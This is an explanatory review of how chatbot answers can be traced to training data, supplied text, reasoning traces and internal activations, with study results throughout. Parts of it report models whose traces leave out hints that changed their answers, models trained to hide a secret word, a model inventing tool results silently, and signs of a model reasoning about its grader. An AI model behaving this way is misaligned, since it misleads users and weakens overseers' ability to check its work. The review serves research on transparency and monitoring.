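Even a relevant match doesn't show that the document influenced the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes, supporting evidence or citations. If a phrase occurs in thousands of documents, the tool shows ten at random, and leaving those ten out of training would probably have changed nothing. The model may also have learned about the Space Needle from pages with different wording, which an exact-word search will miss. In another example from the paper, OLMo calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the same line of arithmetic appears in its training data. The match doesn't show whether the model memorized the line or learned to do the calculation.

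### Estimating which training examples mattered

The most direct way to measure the influence of training data works like the deletion method. A developer trains many models, each on a different random part of the data, and fits weights that predict how the output changes. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reports that accurate weights can require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Training that many large language models is infeasible.

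Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. They ask how the finished model would shift if one training example had counted slightly more. Apart from a sign convention, the score of training example $z_i$ for an output $f(z; \theta^{\star})$ is

$$\nabla_\theta f(z; \theta^{\star})^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_i; \theta^{\star})$$

Here $\theta^{\star}$ is the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The first term describes how much the output depends on each parameter, and the last describes how the example pulls on each parameter. The matrix $H$, between them, describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters move in response. $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it would contain 64 billion billion numbers, and practical methods have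 to approximate it. The formula also assumes that the loss has a simple bowl shape around the final parameters, which is often untrue of neural networks.

TRAK replaces the network with a simpler model for which good formulas exist, compresses the calculations by random projection, and averages the results over a few trained models. On an image task and a small language task, it was as accurate as retraining the model many times and 100 to 1,000 times as fast.

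The texts that most influence a model's answer can be very different from the texts that match it. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 300 million parameters on short texts that stated known facts, then used keyword search and TRAK to look for the texts behind the facts it had newly learned. Keyword search was much better at finding texts that stated the fact. But when the researchers removed the texts each method had chosen and retrained the model, accuracy on those facts fell by 34% without TRAK's choices and by 10% without the keyword matches. Removing the texts that dataset labels marked as stating the facts reduced accuracy by 12%.

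The texts from which the model learned a fact were often not the ones that stated it. The model may have inferred some facts from related texts. This is good evidence against assuming that a text caused an answer because it matches the answer, although the evidence comes from one small model and 50 questions.

It is less clear whether such estimates are accurate for large models. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for datasets as large as OLMo's. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test on language-model pretraining, found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were trying to trace. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*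 (2026) reports that keyword search does better than these estimates on some benchmarks and worse on others, and that repeated information lowers the accuracy of attribution here too.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train the model briefly toward the generated answer and briefly away from it, then check which training samples become easier or harder for the model to predict. They report better results than earlier methods on influence metrics. Attribution methods can disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone in a copyright dispute could pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

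### Training the model to name its data

A developer can train a model in advance to tag its answers by dataset. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each training dataset a tag, such as one for a set of medical questions. Each training example appears in two forms, one with just the question and answer, and one that adds a special debug token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Users get normal answers, while a developer who adds the debug token also gets a tag.

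Mo and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets. On new questions from the same datasets, the models produced the right tag about 96% of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier assigned finished answers to the right dataset about 98% of the time. Even a simple comparison of word sequences reached 94%, so these datasets were easy to tell apart.

Mo and colleagues argue that their models do more than recognize a style. When they converted two of the datasets to multiple choice and allowed only a single letter as an answer, the models still identified the dataset reliably, while the methods that matched finished answers became far less accurate. But the models also received the question, and its topic can reveal the dataset.

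One of their results suggests that the tag does not show where the model learned its answer. The WMDP dataset contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Qwen-3-8B answered 77% of them correctly before the tagged training and 78% afterwards. It must have learned most of what it needed earlier, from data without tags, yet it attached the WMDP tag to every test question from that set. A developer can use the tag to see which dataset an exchange resembles and find data to inspect, but the tag doesn't measure how much that data influenced the answer.

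Mo and colleagues also tested the models on questions that drew on two tagged sources. They sampled ten responses to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared anywhere among the ten. The models succeeded more than 99% of the time, though wrong tags were not penalized. A developer can also block a dataset by putting its tag in the prompt. When this was done, the models refused nearly all questions from that dataset and few other questions.

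DebugLM can't add tags to a finished model. Mo and colleagues haven't tested it with millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that someone could train a model to give false tags that make invented information look credible.

### What could appear on a screen, and who could put it there

| Method | What the screen could show | Delay or cost | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (ContextCite) | Highlighted sentences in the supplied text | About 32 extra runs of the model per answer, which can happen in parallel | Anyone who has the text and can obtain the probability of a fixed answer |
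| Learned attention (AT2) | Highlighted sentences in the supplied text or the reasoning trace | Less than half a run per answer, after about 64,000 runs of preparation | Whoever runs the model and can read its attention weights |
| Word matching (OLMoTrace) | Phrases that also occur in the training data, with the documents | About 4.5 seconds | Whoever has the full training data |
| Influence estimates (TRAK and others) | A ranked list of training examples | Heavy computation over the training data, too slow for live answers at full scale | Whoever has the training data and the model's parameters |
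| Dataset tags (DebugLM) | The name of a dataset | One extra token per answer, after special training | The developer that trains the model |

An organization that runs an open-weight model over its own documents could use either of the first two methods now. Whether it can use them with a closed model depends on what the developer's interface returns. Deletion requires the probability of an existing answer, which an interface that only generates new text doesn't provide. The organization also can't delete text that is hidden from it, such as a system message from OpenAI or the encrypted pages behind Anthropic's web search. The developer can see all of this text, so only the company that runs a commercial chatbot's model could fully map the text that influenced an answer.

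A user can try a rough version of the deletion test by removing the key paragraph from a document, pasting the rest into a new chat, and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model could produce it without that paragraph. If the answer changes, the paragraph may have mattered, or the change may come from random variation in the model's word choice.

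## Does the displayed reasoning show how the answer was reached?

An interface can present three kinds of text as the model's reasoning. A raw trace is the working the model wrote before its answer. A summary is a shorter version of that trace, often written by a second model. The third kind is an explanation the model writes if someone later asks how it got its answer.

Of these, only the raw trace can have helped to produce the answer, because the model writes the answer with the trace in its input. An explanation requested afterwards may still give the right reasons, but the model has to put them together from the conversation and whatever its internal state preserves. When Afendulev and colleagues asked models where an answer came from, the models replied without going back to the document.

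### What current products show

Anthropic and OpenAI return at most a summary of the trace from their hosted models. According to Anthropic's programming guide *Thinking*, a different model summarizes Claude's trace. The model that did the reasoning never receives this summary, so the summary's wording can't have affected the answer. On the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the programming interface omits the summary unless the deploying organization requests it. On several of these models, a user who asks Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may get a refusal.

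An empty reasoning summary doesn't show that the model answered without reasoning. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, quotes the company's settings for summaries ("auto," "concise" and "detailed") and describes a fault that made the "concise" setting return empty summaries. A participant who investigated got the same result on several models.

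*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that Google also shows summaries, while the Chinese company DeepSeek shows the raw reasoning trace of its R1 model. People who open a "thinking" panel in a major commercial chatbot are therefore probably reading a summary.

Anthropic states that Claude draws on its thinking to produce the final answer and that the summary preserves the key ideas of that thinking. The OpenAI reference in the forum thread describes summaries as useful for debugging and understanding the model's reasoning. Both descriptions could be true even if the trace left out a decisive factor, and a user who sees only the summary can't tell whether the trace or the summary left it out.

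### Testing a trace with a hint

Researchers can check for one kind of omission by planting an influence themselves. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint added, such as "Hint: B." If the model answers A without the hint and B with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The researchers then read the trace from the second run to see whether it acknowledges the hint:

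$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{runs where the hint changed the answer and the trace says so}}{\text{runs where the hint changed the answer}}$$

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion attributed to a professor and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, a reader would see an argument for the hinted option and no mention of the hint.

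Both models are much older than current ones, so the percentages may no longer apply. The test also covers only influences that researchers thought to plant, mostly on short exam questions that the model could have answered without much reasoning. A model that needs several steps of arithmetic to reach an answer is less able to leave them out. Answers also vary somewhat from run to run, so a few will switch to the hinted option by chance, and researchers have to correct for that.

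A trace that passes the test by acknowledging the hint could still leave out something else that affected the answer, such as an instruction from the deploying organization.

Still, hints of this kind are common in ordinary use, as when someone types "I think the deadline is March 1, is that right?" If the model agrees because of the suggestion, but the trace reads as if the model found the date independently, the user will mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

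Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after producing reasoning traces that had no meaning a person could read. In such cases, the trace can contribute to the answer without its words describing what the model did.

### Training a model to report what influenced it

The hint test also produces training data, because it shows how each answer changes when the hint is removed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used such results to teach models to predict the change. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, exam questions with a hint at the end. They recorded whether removing the hint changed the model's most likely answer, and to what. The model wrote only an answer, with no reasoning trace. They worded the prompt containing the hint so that removing the hint changed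 the answer about half the time.

Next they trained a copy of Qwen to predict these results on new questions. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size from another company, to predict the same facts about Qwen. The copy of Qwen got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time, and Llama 58.1%. Qwen without this training got it right 8.9% of the time. It usually predicted that the hint would make no difference, predicting a change in only 8.6% of cases.

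Two other tasks concerned the model's internals. In one, the explainer had to predict how replacing some of Qwen's internal activations with those from a different sentence would affect its output. The trained copy of Qwen was right 64.0% of the time, against 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for untrained Qwen.

In the other experiment, explainers described which inputs activate a given internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of that model scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-70B, almost nine times as large, scored 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers connected the two models. But two models closely related to the target, Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, both scored 77. So the advantage seems to come from having internals similar to the target's, even when the explainer is a different model.

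In all three tasks, the facts to be explained came from the model before this training. Training changes a model, so a trained copy might learn to describe the original but misdescribe itself. That would be a serious flaw in a chatbot, since users talk to the trained version.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested for this. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior and penalized it for changing that behavior. The quantity that training minimized was

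$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(e \mid q)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_{\mathcal{M}_0}(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{M}}(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The first term is small when the model $\mathcal{M}$, asked a question $q$ about what would change without the hint, gives a high probability to $e$, the correct explanation of the original model $\mathcal{M}_0$. The second term measures how much $\mathcal{M}$'s answers $y$ to ordinary inputs $x$ differ from those of $\mathcal{M}_0$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on this term.

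Some answers changed anyway, which made the explanations in the training data out of date for those questions. The researchers then compared the model's explanations with both its current and its original behavior. On exam questions with hints where the two behaviors differed, the explanations matched the current behavior 79% of the time.

They repeated the test on two other tasks. In one, the model judged who was at fault in stories from Reddit and had to say whether its verdict would change if the story were told in the first or third person. The figure was 82%. In the other, the model had to say whether the user's stated role affected its decision to refuse a request, and the figure was 63%. The penalty was essential because, without it, the model's behavior moved further and its explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

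The explanations could also cover behavior the model had not been trained to explain. The researchers trained a model to give particular answers to nonsense questions, but trained it to explain only its answers to ordinary exam questions. Its explanations were right for 90.5% of its answers to those nonsense questions and 79.8% of its answers to new ones. A model with the explanation training but without training on the nonsense questions predicted the first model's behavior no better than chance.

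To look for a reason, Guo and colleagues swapped the model's activations between two exam questions. Swaps that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation the same way, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model had come to use some of the same computation for answering and explaining, which would let its explanations change along with its behavior.

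Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is narrow. They trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and the question always named the cue. A user who asks "What influenced this answer?" doesn't know which cue to name. Li and colleagues advise checking such self-descriptions against direct experiments when the stakes are high. An explanation from a trained model is best treated as a quick prediction of what a deletion test would find.

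### Errors that readers can catch

A trace that leaves things out can still reveal a mistake in the steps it does contain. In Anthropic's guide, someone asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary gives three divisions:

$$1071 = 2 \times 462 + 147, \quad 462 = 3 \times 147 + 21, \quad 147 = 7 \times 21 + 0$$

The answer is 21, the last remainder before zero. A reader can check each line with a calculator, and the check is valid even if the model got the answer some other way. A wrong line would be a reason to rework the problem, although the mistake might have come from the summarizer and the answer might still be correct. Readers can check the answer this way because the steps contain everything needed to reach it. A trace for the question about Claude Shannon's birth date might contain only a statement that the model recalls 1916, which gives a reader nothing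 to check.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how often people notice errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one everyday moral scenario, with an image, a short text, a model's step-by-step argument and a verdict that the behavior was acceptable or unacceptable. Some arguments were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants were asked whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

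| Argument | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two-thirds of participants caught a contradiction or an invention, so the visible steps helped them find faults. Missing steps were much harder to detect. Park and colleagues note that some of the removed steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating. But an unacknowledged hint is also missing from the reasoning, and these results suggest that readers would have trouble noticing it. People skimming a chatbot's reasoning may also catch fewer errors than these participants, whom the researchers asked directly about errors.

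Missing steps were also the most common error the researchers found in arguments that six current models produced without tampering. When another model was told to check for missing steps, it caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound arguments.

Missing a planted error left participants' trust about where it would have been without one. They rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, close to the ratings for sound arguments, while those who reported the error gave 3.30 and 1.99. Park and colleagues warn of "blind trust," which seems too strong because trust fell below the middle of the scale even when the argument was sound. The results also can't show whether people read less carefully because they agreed with the verdict or disagreed because they found an error.

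### Confident wording

Fewer people reported errors when the reasoning sounded more confident. Park and colleagues reworded the same arguments with hedges such as "might" or with confident phrases such as "without doubt." The share of participants reporting an error was 50.4% with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These averages appear to include the sound arguments, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. The wording had little effect on participants' agreement or trust.

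In a smaller experiment, by contrast, a single sentence about certainty did change trust. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to six factual questions, each with a step-by-step rationale. The rationale was either correct or flawed, and it ended with a statement that the model was certain, a statement that it was unsure, or neither. Participants accepted 96% of answers with the certain statement, 91% with no statement and 84% with the unsure one. Trust in the information was 4.14, 3.97 and 3.75, respectively, on a five-point scale.

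Participants accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% with a flawed one. The published example suggests that the second figure doesn't show over-reliance, because accepting the answer is the right decision with either rationale. The model is asked whether Miami is on the West Coast and correctly answers no in both versions. In the flawed rationale, it first places Miami in California, then says the city is on the Atlantic and reaches the right conclusion. If the other questions followed this pattern, the experiment measured how much bad reasoning or an expression of doubt deters people from accepting correct answers.

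Sun and colleagues also varied when the rationale appeared. One group saw it with the answer, another after a short delay, and a third only after clicking a button. They found no significant difference between the groups, but with about 23 people in each, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Every group had access to a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether having one helps.

Many participants said they used the steps to check the answer. One liked being able to "see where the bad information was coming from." People can spot a mistake about Miami's location because most adults know roughly where it is.

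### When readers can't check the answer

Palod and colleagues studied people who mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each one eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a dataset built on the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1 had answered half of each participant's problems correctly and half incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

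One group of 25 saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of reasoning: the raw trace, a summary by GPT-4o-mini, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
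| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not the answers are correct. Kim and colleagues reported that pattern for explanations in a 2025 experiment, but Palod and colleagues' figures only partly fit it. The raw trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of both, but by less than 4 points for wrong answers.

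Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments for and against an answer, because only this format clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point drop in acceptance could easily be chance. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the raw trace, 56.7% with arguments on both sides, and 46.7% with the answer alone.

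The average for the raw trace combines two very different acceptance rates. After each judgment, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted about 84% of the wrong answers whose traces they called helpful and about 22% of those whose traces they called unhelpful (calculated from the published rates). Readers may become less wary when a trace reads well, and a confused-looking trace may give them a useful warning. Alternatively, participants may have rated a trace more favorably because they had already decided to accept the answer.

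Participants called the raw trace helpful in 56.5% of cases, the lowest share for any kind of reasoning. They called the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83.0% of cases, and the model that wrote it had played no part in producing the answer.

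## Can a model's internal state be shown to the people who use it?

A reasoning trace can leave out what changed an answer, because the trace is itself text that the model generates. Researchers can also examine the model's calculations directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that Claude turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words again. LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open-weight model from Meta, has 5,120 activations in each layer for every token.

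Operators can't make sense of 5,120 numbers, so someone has to turn them into a label, a score or a sentence, which can introduce mistakes.

### Reading activations with a probe

A linear probe has one weight for each activation. Software multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(x \cdot \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x \cdot \theta}}$$

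Here $x$ is the list of activations, $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts the weighted sum to a probability. Suppose a model had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and a probe for "the user is an adult" had the weights 1, 0.5 and −1. The sum would be 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which the sigmoid would convert to a probability of 73%.

To find the weights, researchers collect examples with known labels and adjust $\theta$ until the probe separates them by label. The model doesn't change. If the probe then works on new examples, the activations must contain the information in a form that a simple formula can extract. The model may or may not use that information when it writes.

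### The proposal for a dashboard

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed displaying such readings next to the chat. They pointed out that cars have gas gauges and ovens have thermometers, while a chatbot gives its user only text. They conjectured that language models contain interpretable representations of the world, and that two of these would be worth showing in almost any application. The User Model represents the person the system is talking to, and the System Model represents the system itself.

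Their example of a User Model comes from Portuguese, where speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used masculine forms with a user who wanted help choosing clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. In English, the same switch could happen with no visible sign. A System Model might include whether the chatbot is producing fiction or fact, which an operator would want to know.

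Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument "tentative and untested." They expected the readings to be unstable and wanted to show them anyway. On a Tesla's screen, nearby cars sometimes flicker and jump between lanes while the driver waits at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the system's picture of the road is imperfect. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case from the history of instruments. Early gas gauges swung wildly as the car moved, but a driver could still tell whether there was any fuel left. Early cockpit instruments were also imprecise, but they were a step toward flying at night. *Dashboards for AI* (2025), a later version of Viégas and Wattenberg's essay, adds that instruments can support rules, as speedometers do with speed limits.

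The comparison is most convincing when people can check the instrument's reading for themselves. A Tesla driver can compare the car's display with the view through the windshield, and a user can compare a chatbot's estimate of their age with their real age. A gauge of the chatbot's honesty would be much harder to check.

### TalkTuner

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard called TalkTuner and tried it on users, which nobody had done with the earlier proposals. It runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B and covers the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

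To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with people whose attributes they knew. No suitable collection existed, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations. For example, they prompted for a chat with a male user that reflected his gender. GPT-4 then classified the attributes from the text, and its answers matched the assigned labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It couldn't reliably classify education.

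TalkTuner's reading probes take their activations from the end of an extra sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is," which the software adds after the user's last message. Chen and colleagues also trained a second set, called control probes, at the end of the user's message itself. These were slightly less accurate as readers but better at changing what the model did. To change its behavior, the software shifts the activations:

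$$x' = x + N\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction of a probe's weights, and $N$ is the strength of the shift, which Chen and colleagues set to 8. The software applied the shift in ten layers and repeated it until the answer was complete. For each attribute, the model answered 30 questions under two opposite settings, such as high and low socioeconomic status, and GPT-4 tried to match each answer to its setting.

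| Attribute | Correct readings (reading probes) | Successful changes (control probes) | Successful changes (reading probes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 96% | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% | 93% |

Some of the changes would matter to someone relying on the answer. Asked about transportation to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who got that answer would have no reason to suspect it depended on a guess about their income.

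TalkTuner shows the model's top guess for each attribute beside the chat, with a percentage. The user can pin an attribute to a different value and ask for a new answer. Nineteen people tried a plain chatbot, a dashboard without controls and the full version while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. The group was unusual in that sixteen were students or researchers, nine had doctorates, and only two were over 35.

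With these real users, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. They were right more often in the synthetic conversations, which suggests that the probes had partly learned how language models imagine people of a given age, gender or education. Averaged over all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Chen and colleagues didn't ask users about their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check the kind of reading used in the Hawaii example.

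The dashboard can correctly show what the system assumes about a user even when that assumption is wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the system was treating him as a woman, which explained the suggestions. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases.

By changing the control settings, nearly half the participants found biased behavior that they would not have seen in a single conversation. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

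Participants liked the dashboard and wanted to keep it. Ten of them linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had guessed their characteristics. That accuracy is a poor guide to whether its answers are true, since a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give them the wrong flight times. The study did not test whether the dashboard led people to accept more right answers or reject more wrong ones.

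### Charts of a chatbot's personality

TalkTuner shows a User Model, while *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents something closer to a System Model for people who design their own chatbots. The designer writes a system prompt, and a chart shows the chatbot's predicted personality.

For each trait, such as empathy, Claude Haiku wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 40 situations to respond to. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, answered all of them, which gave 400 responses. The researchers averaged the activations for the empathetic responses and subtracted the average for the unempathetic ones. The result is a direction $b$, called a persona vector. The persona score of a new system prompt is

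$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

where $a$ is the list of activations at the prompt's last token. A positive score means that the activations lean toward the trait, and a negative score means that they lean toward its opposite. After rescaling, the scores appear in a sunburst chart, a ring of wedges that extend further for stronger traits.

To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku write system prompts meant to express each trait at five levels. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy and four other traits, but only 34% for hallucination, the trait that matters most to someone who needs a true answer.

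Eighty people then designed a chatbot for emotional support and talked to it for ten minutes. About half saw the chart before chatting. Karny and colleagues found no evidence that the chart helped them anticipate unintended behavior, and the two groups revised their prompts about equally often.

This was a weak test of prediction, though, because it compared the groups' confidence in their predictions but not the predictions themselves. Participants rated their chatbot's traits only before anyone saw a chart, and those ratings differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze. Afterwards, both groups gave similar answers about how well they thought they could predict unintended behavior.

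Participants who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more afterwards than those who didn't (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7, p = .042). But their trust hadn't risen significantly more over the session than the other group's, so part of the gap may have existed from the start. They also rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, although they evidently didn't use it to change anything.

The follow-up measured judgment directly. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, recruited 246 people and used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One group saw no chart, one saw a fixed chart for the system prompt, and one saw a chart that changed after every message, with a history of each trait and an alert for the biggest swing. After ten minutes of chatting, participants rated the model on six traits. The researchers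 calculated each person's error as

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}\left(\text{rating}_t - \text{score}_t\right)^2}$$

where $\text{score}_t$ is the model's average internal score for trait $t$ over the conversation. The two groups with charts had smaller errors than the group without one, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.36). The changing chart beat the fixed one by a similar amount (d = −0.32, p = .037), though not when the researchers compared the ratings with the scores at the start or end of the chat. The benefit was concentrated among people talking to a role-playing chatbot, whose scores moved around more.

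Karny and colleagues graded participants against the same kind of score that the chart displayed. They argue that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, because they had to combine readings from the whole conversation. But without independent ratings of the chatbot's replies, the result shows only that people can follow the chart, not that the chart describes the chatbot's behavior better than an attentive reader would.

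One participant in the study asked for advice on making friends, ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating for empathy, although the chatbot's internal empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this rating as the largest possible error, but it could equally be evidence that the score doesn't measure what people mean by empathy. In the first session, when nobody had a chart, people's ratings moved further from the scores after they had read the chatbot's replies. Here too, people may have misjudged the chatbot, or the scores may not measure what people were rating.

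### Putting activations into words

Probes and persona vectors can only measure what their designers chose in advance. Other methods use a second language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

LatentQA trains that second model on questions and answers about the text the first model is processing. Activation Oracles are trained the same way, and according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they accept any question about the activations, phrased in ordinary language. An auditor could ask one whether the user seems to be a child, without first building a probe for age.

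Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic, don't need a question. An NLA has two parts. A verbalizer turns a list of activations $h$ into a description, and a reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the list. The closer the rebuilt list $\hat{h}$ is to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward in training:

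$$\text{reward} = -\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(h_i - \hat{h}_i\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the number of activations. The description therefore has to contain enough information to rebuild them.

The reward also provides a check on the output, because the quality of the reconstruction indicates how much of the original state the text retains, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes. It doesn't indicate whether the text is true, and a verbalizer could score well by repeating the conversation that produced the activations. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both parts also start by learning from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

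*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test by Chalnev of a similar system. The system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev concluded that the high figure mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good."

A better check is to plant a secret in a model and see whether the description reveals it. Researchers have trained "Taboo" models to conceal a secret word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and put the difference into words. This revealed the secret word for most of the models.

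*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B in tests closer to an auditor's work. In one test, Qwen had to state the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. So the descriptions brought out information that Qwen had picked up but didn't report when asked. The far more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an operator might learn as much by giving the text to a stronger model.

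Another test was whether the descriptions could show if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, the kind of question that Li and colleagues trained models to answer about themselves. The descriptions stopped improving on this test after the first fifth of the training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, rerunning the question without the hint is still the best way to find out whether the hint caused the wrong answer.

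The third test is the most relevant to an office that uses a chatbot for routine work. Qwen had to use a broken tool to look up a fact or check a status, and the researchers kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations at those points contained phrases such as "mock license records." But the results varied so much from one training run to the next that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

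The descriptions also contain many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by having another model, the judge, reward true claims and penalize false ones for a short period at the end of training. Longer training of this kind made the descriptions vague. The judge could also check claims only against the text the model had read. This method therefore can't check the claims an auditor most wants, which are about things that appear nowhere in the text, such as an unspoken suspicion.

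Professional auditors can work with this because they can treat a strange sentence as a lead and test it with an experiment. Bazzani and Mossing mention one such lead from work on Claude Opus 4.8. During training, NLA descriptions suggested that the model was sometimes reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer referred to one. A clerk who saw such a sentence next to a draft letter couldn't run the experiment. Describing every token of a long conversation would also take too much computation.

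### Who gets to look

Most tools for inspecting a model's internals serve specialists. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) list 11 existing interfaces in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* and find that only three serve lay users: TalkTuner, Neural Transparency and its follow-up. The list includes only some examples, and the paper shares authors with all three. Still, the pattern also holds for Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform that caters mainly to researchers. Its listed releases include NLAs and an experimental "Drift Calibrator" from a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab.

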